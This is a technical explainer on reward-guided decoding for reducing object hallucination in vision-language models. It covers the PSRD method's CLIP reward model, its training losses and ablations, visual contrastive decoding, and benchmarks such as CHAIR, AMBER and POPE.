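# Small reward models that guide decoding to reduce hallucination in vision-language models

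## Why vision-language models hallucinate and how a score can guide their text

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input, so it can describe a photograph or answer questions about one. It also hallucinates, meaning it writes text the image does not support, most often by naming an object that is not there. In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), human checkers found hallucinations in 45.9% of the answers they checked from GPT-4V, then the most advanced vision-language model.

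One remedy is to retrain the model on better answers. Guided decoding instead leaves the weights of the model, called the base model, fixed and steers the text as it is generated. A second, usually much smaller model, the reward model, scores each candidate piece of text on how well it agrees with the image, and the decoding program keeps pieces that score well. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents PSRD, a method in which the reward model learns from the base model's own judgements of its phrases. A phrase here is a short unit of text bounded by punctuation or a conjunction.

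### How a caption comes about

Most work on guided decoding reports results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). It is small and old by the standards of 2026, but its design is simple and typical. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes its three parts. An image encoder divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and produces one vector for each, 576 in all. A two-layer network, the projector, maps these vectors into the space the language model uses to represent words. The language model, Vicuna-7B, has about seven billion parameters and processes the image vectors as if they were the first words of the text.

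The text then comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the model computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities:

p(next token | image, request, text so far) ∝ exp(logit of that token)

The chosen token joins the text, and the step repeats.

A model can choose the next token in several ways. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, which makes results reproducible. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A temperature setting makes the draw more or less random, top-k sampling restricts it to the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling restricts it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each of them, and retains those with the highest overall probability. Wang, Xu and colleagues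 (2026) explain in their decoding survey, *Beyond Tokens*, that beam search can therefore find a good continuation that starts with an unlikely word, which greedy decoding misses.

These rules all rely on the model's probabilities rather than comparing the text with the image, and those probabilities mix what the image shows with what usually follows in text. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a captioning model that wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture without a fork. A model given only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while a model given only the preceding words predicted fork, spoon and bowl as the last word. Among the captioning models in the study, those that hallucinated more made errors closer to the text-only predictions.

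Newer models show the same pull. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, showed models a picture of a black banana and gradually added noise. As the noise increased, the probability of "black" fell and the models began to favour "yellow" and "green", the colours bananas usually have in text. Hallucinations also reflect training data. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, examined four models and found that about half of the objects they hallucinated were among the ten most frequent in COCO, the photo collection behind much of their training data. Frequent objects also make up much of what a model names correctly, so that share alone is weak evidence of the training data's influence. The banana experiment gives more direct evidence,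 because only the image changed.

One wrong word can also lead to others. Rohrbach and colleagues blocked a captioning model from naming absent objects and compared its captions with the unblocked ones. The words after a hallucinated word differed 47.3% of the time, and hallucinating a cat could lead the model to hallucinate a chair too. This is a reason to intervene during generation instead of correcting a finished caption.

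### Three ways to use a score

Write R(image, text) for the reward model's score. The simplest use is to let the base model sample k complete responses and keep the best:

chosen response = the yᵢ among y₁, …, yₖ with the highest R(image, yᵢ)

This requires no access to the inside of the base model, but one bad phrase spoils an otherwise good candidate.

The choice can also come earlier and more often. At each step the base model proposes k continuations s₁, …, sₖ, each a phrase or a sentence long, and the program appends the best one before going on:

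new text = text so far + the sᵢ with the highest R(image, text so far + sᵢ)

MRGD, whose reward models are trained partly on preference data, chooses this way. The MRGD experiments in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* use k = 30.

A small calculation shows why it helps to choose between candidates frequently. Suppose that a caption has five phrases, that each has an independent 0.8 probability of being free of error, and that the scorer is always right. A single caption is free of error with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. Choosing the best of five full captions raises this to 86%, and choosing the best of five versions of each phrase raises it to 99.8% for the same amount of generated text. Actual gains are smaller because real scorers make mistakes, and having more candidates makes it more likely that a false phrase will score well by accident.

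The finest-grained use of a score is to reweight every next token. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, worked this out for text-only models. They wanted text with a chosen attribute, such as a formal tone, from a language model without retraining it. Bayes' rule gives

p(token | text, attribute) ∝ p(token | text) · p(attribute | text + token)

The language model already supplies the first factor on the right. A small classifier supplies the second by taking the text with the candidate token added and estimating whether the finished text will have the attribute. To train it to make this prediction from unfinished text, Yang and Klein cut each labelled example at every point and gave each fragment the label of the complete text. To save time, the classifier scores only the 200 most probable tokens at each step.

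The fork example, with invented numbers, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the attribute is "every object in the caption is in the image", the text so far is "A plate of food with broccoli and a", and the picture contains a carrot and a bowl but no fork.

| Candidate | Base model's probability | Classifier's probability | Product | Probability after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
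| carrot | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| bowl | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The products add up to 0.50, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. Greedy decoding now writes "carrot" instead of "fork", though sampling would still write "fork" one time in ten. If the classifier's values were all half as large, the last column would stay the same, so a scorer that is too strict or too lenient by the same factor for every word does no harm here. The same error can change the output of methods that accept any text above a fixed threshold.

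Yang and Klein tested the idea on a hard constraint. They gave GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and required a second line that had the right metre and rhyme and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task. The unguided model never succeeded, and neither did PPLM, an earlier method that uses gradients to change the language model's internal states during generation. FUDGE did make the text less fluent, raising perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, from 44.3 to 70.9. Other precursors to FUDGE included GeDi, which used language models trained on particular attributes as its scorers, and weighted decoding, which also adjusted token scores directly but scored the text so far without predicting how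 it would end.

Reweighting 200 candidates per step takes 20,000 scores for a 100-token caption, so the scorer has to be tiny or share work across candidates. Choosing among phrases takes far fewer scores, and each score applies to text that already contains a claim about the image.

### Self-evaluation and distillation

A reward model needs labels, which people can supply. For *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) paid about $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons between responses. Self-evaluation avoids that expense. The program shows the base model an image and one of the model's own phrases, asks whether the phrase is accurate, and reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Zhang and colleagues prompt the model to check objects, quantities, positions and attributes, and to answer "yes" only if everything matches. A phrase with a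 "yes" probability of 0.05 is probably a hallucination, while a probability of 0.52 gives little indication either way.

A model can catch some of the errors it has just made. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging is easier than generating, because a faithful description has to stay grounded in the image over a long stretch of text, while a judgement concerns one claim. This ability varies with the type of error. In *AMBER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA-1.5 yes/no questions. When the correct answer was "no", the model gave it for 71.5% of the questions about absent objects, 60.2% of those about contact between objects and 51.0% of those about attributes such as colour, number or action. Labels from such a model should therefore be more accurate for objects that are absent from the image than for wrong colours or counts.

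Self-evaluation during generation is also slow. Each query takes another pass through all seven billion parameters of a model like LLaVA-1.5-7B, and a method that tries several versions of a phrase needs a query for each one. Trying five versions of each of twelve phrases adds sixty queries for one caption. Zhang and colleagues reject direct querying for this reason.

In distillation, a large model, the teacher, judges a big collection of phrases once, before anyone uses the system. A small model, the student, is then trained to reproduce those judgements, and only the student runs during generation. The student can learn the teacher's errors, and it also adds its own.

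The student in PSRD starts from CLIP, a pair of encoders that place images and texts in one vector space, with matching images and texts close together. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image vector v and the text vector t:

R(image, phrase) = cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

The maximum value is 1, and higher values mean a closer match. This design suits repeated scoring because the image is encoded only once per caption and each new phrase takes one pass through a small text encoder. However, CLIP as released measures general similarity, so "a dog and a cat on a sofa" can score high for a photograph of a dog alone on a sofa. Training on the teacher's labels has to make the model better at distinguishing such captions from accurate ones.

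### Visual contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding works without a reward model. It lowers the probability of tokens that the base model would also produce from a degraded image, on the reasoning that such tokens owe little to the image. The best-known version is visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Leng and colleagues built on their noise experiment. At every step the base model runs twice, once with the original image and once with a noisy copy, and VCD combines the two sets of logits:

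p_VCD(token) = softmax[(1 + α) · logit(token | image) − α · logit(token | noisy image)]

The strength parameter α controls the weight given to the difference between the two runs. At α = 0 the formula reduces to ordinary decoding, and Leng and colleagues use α = 1 by default. Suppose that for the black banana, "yellow" has a logit of 2.2 with the clear image and 2.5 with the noisy one, while "black" has 2.0 and 0.5. Ordinary greedy decoding picks "yellow". With α = 1, "yellow" gets 2 × 2.2 − 2.5 = 1.9 and "black" gets 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5, so decoding picks "black". With these numbers, "black" wins for any α above about 0.11.

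The subtraction also penalizes tokens that are probable in both runs for good reasons, such as grammar. VCD therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the original image is at least β times that of the top token, with β = 0.1 by default. Leng and colleagues describe VCD's overhead as minimal, but they compare it with methods that need extra training or outside models. *ClearSight* (2025) lists the extra inference time as one of VCD's two main drawbacks. The other is that subtracting language habits makes the text less coherent.

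Later variants change what the model contrasts. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes several: M3ID removes the image, ICD alters the instruction, and HALC compares different fields of view within the image. VCD applies the same α at every token, regardless of the token's risk of hallucination. A reward model can indicate where to intervene and how strongly, and PSRD combines one with contrastive decoding in this way.

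### Metrics and benchmarks

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the standard metric, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). Suppose annotators list eight objects in a photograph: dog, sofa, cushion, lamp, rug, window, book and clock. A model writes, "A dog lies on a sofa beside a cushion, with a cat and a lamp behind it." The caption names five objects, but the cat is not in the photograph.

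CHAIR = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned = 1/5 = 20%

coverage = present objects mentioned / all objects present = 4/8 = 50%

The response-level hallucination rate is the share of responses that mention at least one object absent from the image. This caption counts as one such response, and would still count as one if it mentioned four absent objects. Papers that use COCO write CHAIR_i for the share of object mentions that are hallucinated, CHAIR_s for the response-level rate and recall for coverage. AMBER's names for these are CHAIR, Hal and Cover.

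Coverage matters because a model can easily avoid errors by saying less. "A dog lies on a sofa" has a CHAIR of zero but a coverage of only 25%. VCD has a milder form of this problem. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, it lowers the AMBER CHAIR of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 7.8% to 6.7%, but coverage also falls, from 51.0% to 46.5%. The response-level rate penalises fuller descriptions, because a response that names more objects has more chances to include a wrong one. On AMBER, Wang and colleagues measured a lower CHAIR for GPT-4V than for the open model CogVLM (4.6% against 5.6%) but a higher response-level rate (30.7% against 23.6%). GPT-4V covered 67.1% of the objects and CogVLM 57.2%.

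**COCO** is a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. CHAIR counts an object as present if either the labels or the human-written captions include it, uses a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person, and ignores everything outside the 80 kinds. A common protocol, which *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) follows, uses 500 random validation images and allows up to 512 new tokens. The wording of the request can greatly change the result. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA model to "Provide a brief description of the given image" instead of "Generate a short caption of the image", the response-level rate rose from 32.7% to 62.7%.

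**AMBER** has 1,004 images chosen to avoid common training data. Annotators listed all visible objects, including background such as floors. The model describes each image, and a fourth score, Cog, is the share of mentioned objects that annotators had marked in advance as absent but easy to imagine. Separate yes/no questions test objects, attributes and relations. AMBER computes CHAIR for each response and averages the results, whereas the COCO version pools all mentions. If one caption has one wrong object out of two and another has none out of eight, the average is 25% and the pooled figure is 10%.

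The two benchmarks give very different pictures of the same model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding, *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* reports:

| Metric | COCO | AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | 15.05% | 7.6% |
| Response-level hallucination rate | 48.94% | 31.8% |
| Coverage | 81.30% | 49.3% |

Yu and colleagues' version of **Object HalBench** uses 300 COCO images and eight differently worded requests for a detailed description. ChatGPT extracts the objects from each response. The benchmark reports a response-level hallucination rate and the share of object mentions that are wrong. Yu and colleagues obtained 46.3% and 22.6% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, but Zhang and colleagues list the same figures as the baseline for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the size of PSRD's improvement on this benchmark is less certain than it looks.

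**MMHal-Bench** tests for more than object hallucinations. Sun and colleagues wrote 96 questions about 96 images, covering attributes, counting, spatial relations and other types, and picked questions on which an early 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model hallucinated. GPT-4 rates the answers without seeing the image, using a list of the image's contents and a human-written answer. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges in 94% of cases. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 unreliable at detecting hallucinations because the written annotations are incomplete, so they used human raters for that part. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can also score well.

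**POPE**, by Li and colleagues, tests models with yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions are about objects in the image. The rest are about absent objects, which are picked at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from objects that often appear together with those in the image. The last set, called adversarial, targets the habits that lead to hallucination. POPE reports accuracy and F1, which combines precision and recall. In tests by Leng and colleagues, VCD raised F1 by up to 7.4 points. However, a one-word answer leaves guided decoding very little text to steer, and both Sun and colleagues and Yu and colleagues found that yes/no results can poorly predict what a model writes in a long description.

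## Training a small reward model on a model's judgements of its own phrases: PSRD

PSRD stands for Phase-wise Self-Reward Decoding. Zhang and colleagues use "phase" to mean a phrase. The reward model is a CLIP student that learns to reproduce LLaVA-1.5-7B's judgements of phrases from its own captions. To produce the training data, LLaVA-1.5-7B writes captions under conditions that make it hallucinate, a program cuts the captions into phrases, and LLaVA-1.5-7B judges each phrase against the image.

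### Eliciting hallucinations

The photographs come from the COCO training set. Most phrases in an ordinary caption are correct, so such captions would provide few errors to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore collect captions in four settings, pairing each of two versions of the image with each of two requests.

The image is either the original or a copy with Gaussian noise, a random amount added to every pixel value. The noise has a standard deviation between 0.2 and 0.6, which is large if pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). As in visual contrastive decoding, the noise pushes the model towards what usually appears in text.

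The model receives either a standard request for a description or a speculative one. The speculative request is to describe what is clearly there and then add objects, characters or details that could plausibly be in or around the scene. It also includes an instruction to keep everything grounded in what is observable, which seems inconsistent with the request for additions. For a dog on a sofa, the model might add "with a cup of tea on a table nearby". Like most naturally occurring hallucinations, such an addition is fluent and fits the scene.

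PSRD then splits each caption at punctuation marks and conjunctions, but only where spaCy, a grammar-analysis program, finds a boundary between units of meaning. In "a black and white dog lies on the sofa, and a lamp stands behind it", only the second "and" should produce a split. Labels are more useful on short units, because labelling a whole caption "wrong" would give CLIP no information about which claim was false.

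Even with the noise and the speculative request, the final training set has about 400,000 grounded phrases and only 40,000 hallucinated ones.

### Labels from self-evaluation

Each phrase goes back to LLaVA-1.5-7B together with the clean image, even if the model wrote the phrase from a noisy copy. The prompt includes the phrase and a list of the objects it mentions. The model's answer gives the label, and its probabilities for the two possible answers give two confidences:

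p⁺ = probability that the phrase is grounded ("yes")

p⁻ = probability that the phrase is hallucinated ("no")

A phrase gets a "yes" only if every detail matches the image, so "a small brown dog on a grey sofa" should get the same label as an invented cat if the sofa is blue. The student learns from these labels that a phrase is wrong, but not which word makes it wrong.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence on this step in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption 500 COCO images and picked out every object that CHAIR counted as hallucinated. For each one, they asked the same model a question such as "Is there a clock in the image?" and deleted the object if the answer was no. This cut the response-level hallucination rate from 49.0% to 36.0% and CHAIR from 14.3% to 9.3%. The two CHAIR figures imply that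 the model rejected slightly under four in ten of its wrong mentions, so most of them stayed in the captions.

Chen and colleagues asked only about hallucinated objects, so their experiment could not measure false alarms, where the model rejects an object that is really there. A model that answered "no" to every question would have got a perfect result. Zhang and colleagues report 87% accuracy for their own labels on AMBER, but that figure also counts the correct phrases the model rightly accepts.

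Labels of this kind may be much worse for newer models, which make subtler mistakes. In *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), human annotators checked about 104,000 sentences, most of them from captions by recent vision-language models. Models then scored how well each sentence matched its image. *HalDec-Bench* reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (chance is 50%). LLaVA-NeXT-72B, a later relative of PSRD's teacher with ten times as many parameters, averaged 55.9% overall and 56.6% on its own captions. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 79.8%.

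These numbers do not transfer directly to PSRD. The sentences averaged about 18 words, far longer than a typical phrase, and the judges wrote out a score from 0 to 100, whereas PSRD uses the probabilities of a yes or no answer. Still, the gap between LLaVA-NeXT-72B and Gemini 3 Pro is large enough to raise the question of why the reward model should be trained on a model's judgements of its own phrases at all.

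Zhang and colleagues want to avoid outside supervision. Using a stronger model to train a weaker one can also backfire. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on captions by the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B, it hallucinated more than before. They attribute this to captions that mention details too fine for LLaVA-1.5-7B to detect, so it learns to guess. The risk is smaller for a reward model, because the base model isn't trained to write anything. But CLIP could also receive labels that depend on details it cannot detect.

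In practice, PSRD's reward is a "self-reward" only for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues also guide InstructBLIP-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B, but with the reward model trained on LLaVA-1.5-7B's judgements. InstructBLIP-7B was poor at detecting its own hallucinations, and a reward model trained on LLaVA-NeXT-7B's judgements brought no substantial gain. Zhang and colleagues reasonably present this reuse as a sign that the reward model generalizes well. However, guiding a model with a reward model trained on its own judgements has worked for only one of the three models they tried or considered.

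### Three losses

Each training example combines an image with one grounded and one hallucinated phrase about it. With v as the image vector and t⁺ and t⁻ as the vectors of the two phrases, the rewards are c⁺ = cos(v, t⁺) and c⁻ = cos(v, t⁻). Training should make c⁺ large and c⁻ small. How much an example counts depends on the teacher's confidence in its labels:

w = p⁺(grounded phrase) · p⁻(hallucinated phrase)

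Each confidence must come from its own phrase, although the paper's notation gives both the same index. Zhang and colleagues introduce the weights to suppress unreliable labels. If both confidences came from one phrase, their product would be largest when the teacher was completely undecided (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) and would fall to about 0.05 when it was 95% sure, so the least reliable labels would count most.

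The discriminative loss treats the two cosines as logits in a choice between the phrases:

L_disc = −w · log[exp(c⁺) / (exp(c⁺) + exp(c⁻))]

The loss falls only slowly as the grounded phrase's cosine rises above the other phrase's. Without the weight, it is 0.69 when the cosines are equal and still 0.55 when the grounded phrase's is higher by 0.3. CLIP's original training loss divides the cosines by a temperature, which magnifies small differences. PSRD's formula has no such factor, so its loss pushes the two cosines apart weakly and with almost the same strength for every pair, including pairs that CLIP already ranks correctly.

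The margin loss requires the grounded phrase to lead by at least δ, which is 0.3:

L_margin = w · max(0, c⁻ − c⁺ + δ)

Once the lead reaches 0.3, this loss is zero and the pair has no further effect on it.

The consistency loss compares two hallucinated phrases, k and k′, about the same image:

L_cons = p⁻ₖ · p⁻ₖ′ · (1 − cos(t⁻ₖ, t⁻ₖ′))

It pulls the vectors of the two phrases together. Zhang and colleagues do this to make the reward model less sensitive to the many forms a hallucination can take.

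The reasoning behind this last loss is not straightforward, because CLIP encodes text without access to the image. The phrase "a cat on the rug" has the same vector whether it is true of the image or a hallucination, so the text encoder cannot learn to put all hallucinations in one region. An easy way to reduce the loss is to move all phrase vectors closer together, which the other two losses counteract. As this would suggest, Zhang and colleagues find that adding the consistency loss squeezes the scores of both groups into a narrower range. But it also separates the two groups better, leaving an overlap of 0.348 between their distributions.

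The total adds the losses, averaged over the training data, with fixed multipliers:

L = 1.0 · L_disc + 2.4 · L_margin + 0.1 · L_cons

The consistency loss gets the smallest multiplier because it is numerically the largest early in training and would otherwise dominate.

### One pair, step by step

Take a photograph of a dog alone on a sofa. The grounded phrase is "a dog lies on a sofa", and the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. The hallucinated phrase is "a cat sits beside it", for which "no" has a probability of 0.90. Suppose that CLIP starts with cosines of 0.27 for the dog and 0.22 for the cat. It already ranks the phrases correctly, but the lead is only 0.05:

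w = 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

L_margin = 0.855 × max(0, 0.22 − 0.27 + 0.30) = 0.855 × 0.25 ≈ 0.214

A second pair has the same cosines, but the teacher is much less sure about both labels:

| | Confident pair | Doubtful pair |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's p⁺ for the grounded phrase | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Teacher's p⁻ for the hallucinated phrase | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Weight w | 0.855 | 0.330 |
| Margin loss before weighting | 0.25 | 0.25 |
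| Margin loss after weighting | 0.214 | 0.083 |

The doubtful pair has about 40% as much influence as the confident one. If training moves the confident pair's cosines to 0.45 and 0.10, the lead is 0.35 and that pair's margin loss drops to zero.

The weights reduce the influence of doubtful labels but do not remove it. If the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to one, the teacher's preferred answer has a probability of at least 0.5, so w is at least 0.25. The weights also do not protect against confident mistakes. If the teacher is 95% sure that a cushion is a dog, the false label counts almost fully.

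A margin of 0.3 is also large for CLIP cosines. *CLIPScore* (2021), which grades captions using CLIP without further training, multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to spread the scores over roughly zero to one. The raw cosines of the CLIP version it uses therefore run from about 0 to 0.4. A margin of 0.3 is three quarters of that range, so nearly every pair will start with a smaller gap than the margin requires.

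Zhang and colleagues trained the reward model for five passes through the data, using stochastic gradient descent with 64 examples per batch. This took 7.5 hours on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards, or 60 card-hours. The figure covers training CLIP but not the time a seven-billion-parameter model took to write the captions and judge about 440,000 phrases.

### Why CLIP needs the training

CLIP learned from image–caption pairs from the internet. For each image, it had to pick the right caption from a batch in which the wrong captions described other images. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024) point out in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* that this task is too easy. If the other captions are about a harbour and a birthday cake, a model can match a photograph of a dog on a sofa with its caption without checking whether there is also a cat.

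They tested this with images that each had one correct caption and 27 wrong ones. GPT-4 wrote the wrong captions by adding absent objects to the correct one, removing objects that were present or altering details. The version of CLIP that LLaVA-1.5 uses as its image encoder gave the correct caption the highest score for only 23.3% of the images, compared with 3.6% for random choice. After fine-tuning on 16,000 images with wrong captions of the same kind, it did so for 88.8%. Training on just 160 images raised accuracy from about 20% to 60%.

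The same procedure produced the training and test captions, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with how GPT-4 edits captions. But the improvement extended to new objects, with the fine-tuned model scoring 88.4% on a test set containing kinds of object that do not appear in COCO.

Zhang and colleagues tried untrained CLIP in PSRD's place as the scorer for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The results on AMBER were:

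| Metric | No guidance | Untrained CLIP | PSRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | 7.8% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| Coverage | 51.0% | 41.7% | 48.2% |
| Response-level hallucination rate | 36.4% | 24.4% | 20.1% |
| Cog | 4.2% | 1.4% | 2.0% |

Untrained CLIP has a worse CHAIR score than no guidance, but a much better response-level rate and the lowest Cog score, which measures mentions of easily imagined objects that are absent. These results can all be true because its captions mention far fewer of the objects in the image. Fewer captions contain errors, but in those that do, errors make up a larger share of the objects mentioned. AMBER averages CHAIR over all responses, counting those without errors as zero, so dividing CHAIR by the response-level rate gives the average of this share. It is 21% without guidance, 36% with untrained CLIP and 19% with PSRD.

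The comparison may be somewhat unfair to untrained CLIP. PSRD accepts a phrase when its score passes a fixed threshold, and Zhang and colleagues do not report adjusting that threshold for CLIP's different score range. If they kept it at 30, presumably a cosine of 0.30, many correct phrases would have failed and triggered needless changes, which would fit the large loss of coverage.

The length of the text being scored also affects accuracy. *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) tested untrained CLIP on the captions by Liu and colleagues, scoring the parts of each caption as well as the whole. This improved accuracy by up to 39.6%, but accuracy was still 21.8% to 38.6% below that of the trained models. PSRD already scores short phrases, so its untrained baseline should have had part of this advantage, and training still made a large difference.

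### Which parts of the training matter

Zhang and colleagues removed one component at a time, trained a new reward model each time, and used that model to guide LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER. They also tested how well each reward model classifies sentences in MHal-detect, a set of image descriptions with human labels for hallucinations.

| Training | CHAIR (AMBER) | Coverage (AMBER) | Response-level rate (AMBER) | F1 (MHal-detect) |
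|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.9% | 48.2% | 20.1% | 81.7% |
| Without confidence weights | 4.7% | 46.0% | 20.0% | 80.6% |
| Without discriminative loss | 4.9% | 46.2% | 20.9% | 76.5% |
| Without margin loss | 5.3% | 46.9% | 23.9% | 79.0% |
| Without consistency loss | 5.0% | 47.7% | 24.7% | 80.1% |

Removing any of the four components raises CHAIR and lowers both coverage and F1, so the table, taken alone, suggests that all four help. The confidence weights have the smallest effect. Without them, CHAIR rises by 0.8 points and the response-level rate hardly changes.

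A second experiment makes these differences harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues kept every component and changed only the loss multipliers or the margin. Across 13 variants, CHAIR ranged from 4.0% to 5.2%, with a median of 4.5%. That range is about as wide as the effects in the table above, though they take it as evidence that the method is not sensitive to its settings. Reducing the margin from 0.3 to 0.2 gives 5.2%, which is higher than the 4.7% from removing the confidence weights altogether.

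CHAIR also shows no clear trend as the margin changes. It is 4.5% at a margin of 0.05, 4.4% at 0.1, 5.2% at 0.2, 3.9% at 0.3 and 4.5% at 0.4. A real effect of the margin would probably be smoother, so much of this looks like chance variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues report only one result for each variant, so we can't tell how much results would vary if the same training were repeated.

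In the ablations, the response-level rate is 23.9% without the margin loss and 24.7% without the consistency loss, just above the range of 18.8% to 23.8% across the 13 variants. Removing the discriminative loss lowers F1 on MHal-detect by 5.2 points and precision from 87.8% to 73.9%, by far the largest changes on that test. The confidence weights make sense in principle, but the evidence for them is the weakest, because their measured effect on AMBER is no larger than that of a small change in settings.

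The default settings also have the lowest CHAIR of all 14 combinations, 3.9%, on the benchmark used for PSRD's main results. Zhang and colleagues say they chose the multipliers to balance the sizes of the losses, not to suit a benchmark. Even so, a fresh training run would probably do slightly worse than 3.9%, and the median of 4.5% may be a more realistic expectation. That is still far below the unguided model's 7.8%.

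Margins of 0.4 and 0.5 produced identical results on all four AMBER scores. This would happen if, during training, the reward model never scored a grounded phrase at least 0.4 higher than the hallucinated phrase it was paired with. The margin loss would then have the same gradient at either setting, and both runs would end with the same model. In that case, raising the margin above 0.4 would not make the model separate grounded and hallucinated phrases any further.

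Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that the training examples matter more than the exact form of the loss. When they trained a smaller version of CLIP with its ordinary loss, adding only the hallucinated captions as wrong answers, accuracy on their test rose from 14.3% to 80.1%. Adding two margin losses raised it to 82.5%.

### Induced and natural errors

If the training examples matter most, they should resemble the errors the reward model will have to detect. Some of the errors in PSRD's training examples come from noisy images and a request to speculate, but in use the base model describes clean images in response to ordinary requests.

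Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of error on four averages:

| Errors | Hallucinated objects | Unsupported ratio | Semantic drift | Noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 18.85 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Induced, as in training | 22.30 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The figures are nearly identical, apart from the higher number of hallucinated objects. In a separate test with noise alone, the unsupported ratio stayed at 0.84 to 0.85 with weak noise and rose to 0.97 with the strongest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the induced errors keep the main characteristics of natural ones and are not just random text.

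The comparison supports the second half of that conclusion. If noise and speculation had made the model write nonsense, some of these averages should have shifted, as they do under extreme noise. Averages aren't enough to support the first half, because natural errors could be mostly extra chairs and cups, and induced ones mostly birds, passers-by and cups of tea, with the same number of unsupported objects in each. Zhang and colleagues also name the four measures without defining them, so it is unclear what differences the measures could detect. The separate noise test used standard deviations of about 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, which leaves out nearly all of the 0.2 to 0.6 range used in the training data.

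Research on hallucination detection gives reasons for caution about deliberately provoked errors. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) reviews benchmarks for text-only models and distinguishes errors that arise in normal use from errors that a model makes under conditions designed to provoke them. The provoked errors are genuine model output, but they over-represent the kinds of failure the conditions encourage. PSRD's speculative request, for example, encourages added objects more than wrong colours or counts. In machine translation, *HalOmi* (2023) compares detection methods on natural translations and on output produced under perturbation, and finds that conclusions from the perturbed output probably do not hold for natural errors. *HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) raises a related concern about vision-language benchmarks in which people or programs insert the errors, and uses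 only unedited model responses in its own benchmark. PSRD's errors are closer to natural ones than inserted errors are, because LLaVA-1.5-7B writes every phrase itself.

The labelling step may skew the training errors further. When LLaVA-1.5-7B describes a clean image and later judges the description, it is given the same picture both times. If it mistook a brown cushion for a dog while writing, it will probably do so again while judging, and the phrase will be labelled grounded. Errors from a noisy copy should be easier to reject, because the model judges them with a better view than it had when writing. Inventions prompted by the speculative request should also be fairly easy to reject. The 40,000 hallucinated phrases are therefore likely to contain many guesses and inventions but too few misperceptions, some of which are among the 400,000 grounded phrases instead.

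PSRD still halves CHAIR compared with the unguided model on AMBER, where the model writes ordinary captions of clean images, so what CLIP learns from induced errors must carry over considerably to natural ones. How much better it would do if trained only on natural errors is unknown. One could find out by training one reward model on natural errors and another on the same number of induced errors, with human labels for both, and comparing them on ordinary captions.

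## Changing the text as it is written: how PSRD uses its reward model

PSRD uses the trained reward model to check a caption while the base model writes it. The reward model scores each phrase as soon as it is complete. If the score is too low, PSRD returns to the start of the phrase and has the base model write it differently, until a version passes or no options remain.

### Where errors occur

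The decision to go back to the start of the phrase comes from a measurement. Zhang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption 500 random COCO images, split the captions into phrases and marked hallucinated words following the CHAIR protocol. A word's position j runs from 0 at the start of its phrase to 1 at the end, which makes long and short phrases comparable. For the k-th phrase of a caption, the word-level rate is

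rate(k, j) = captions with a hallucinated word at position j of phrase k / all captions

This rate peaked at the start of each phrase and then fell. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the start is hard because the model has to choose something new to describe and match it to the image, whereas the rest of the phrase can build on that choice.

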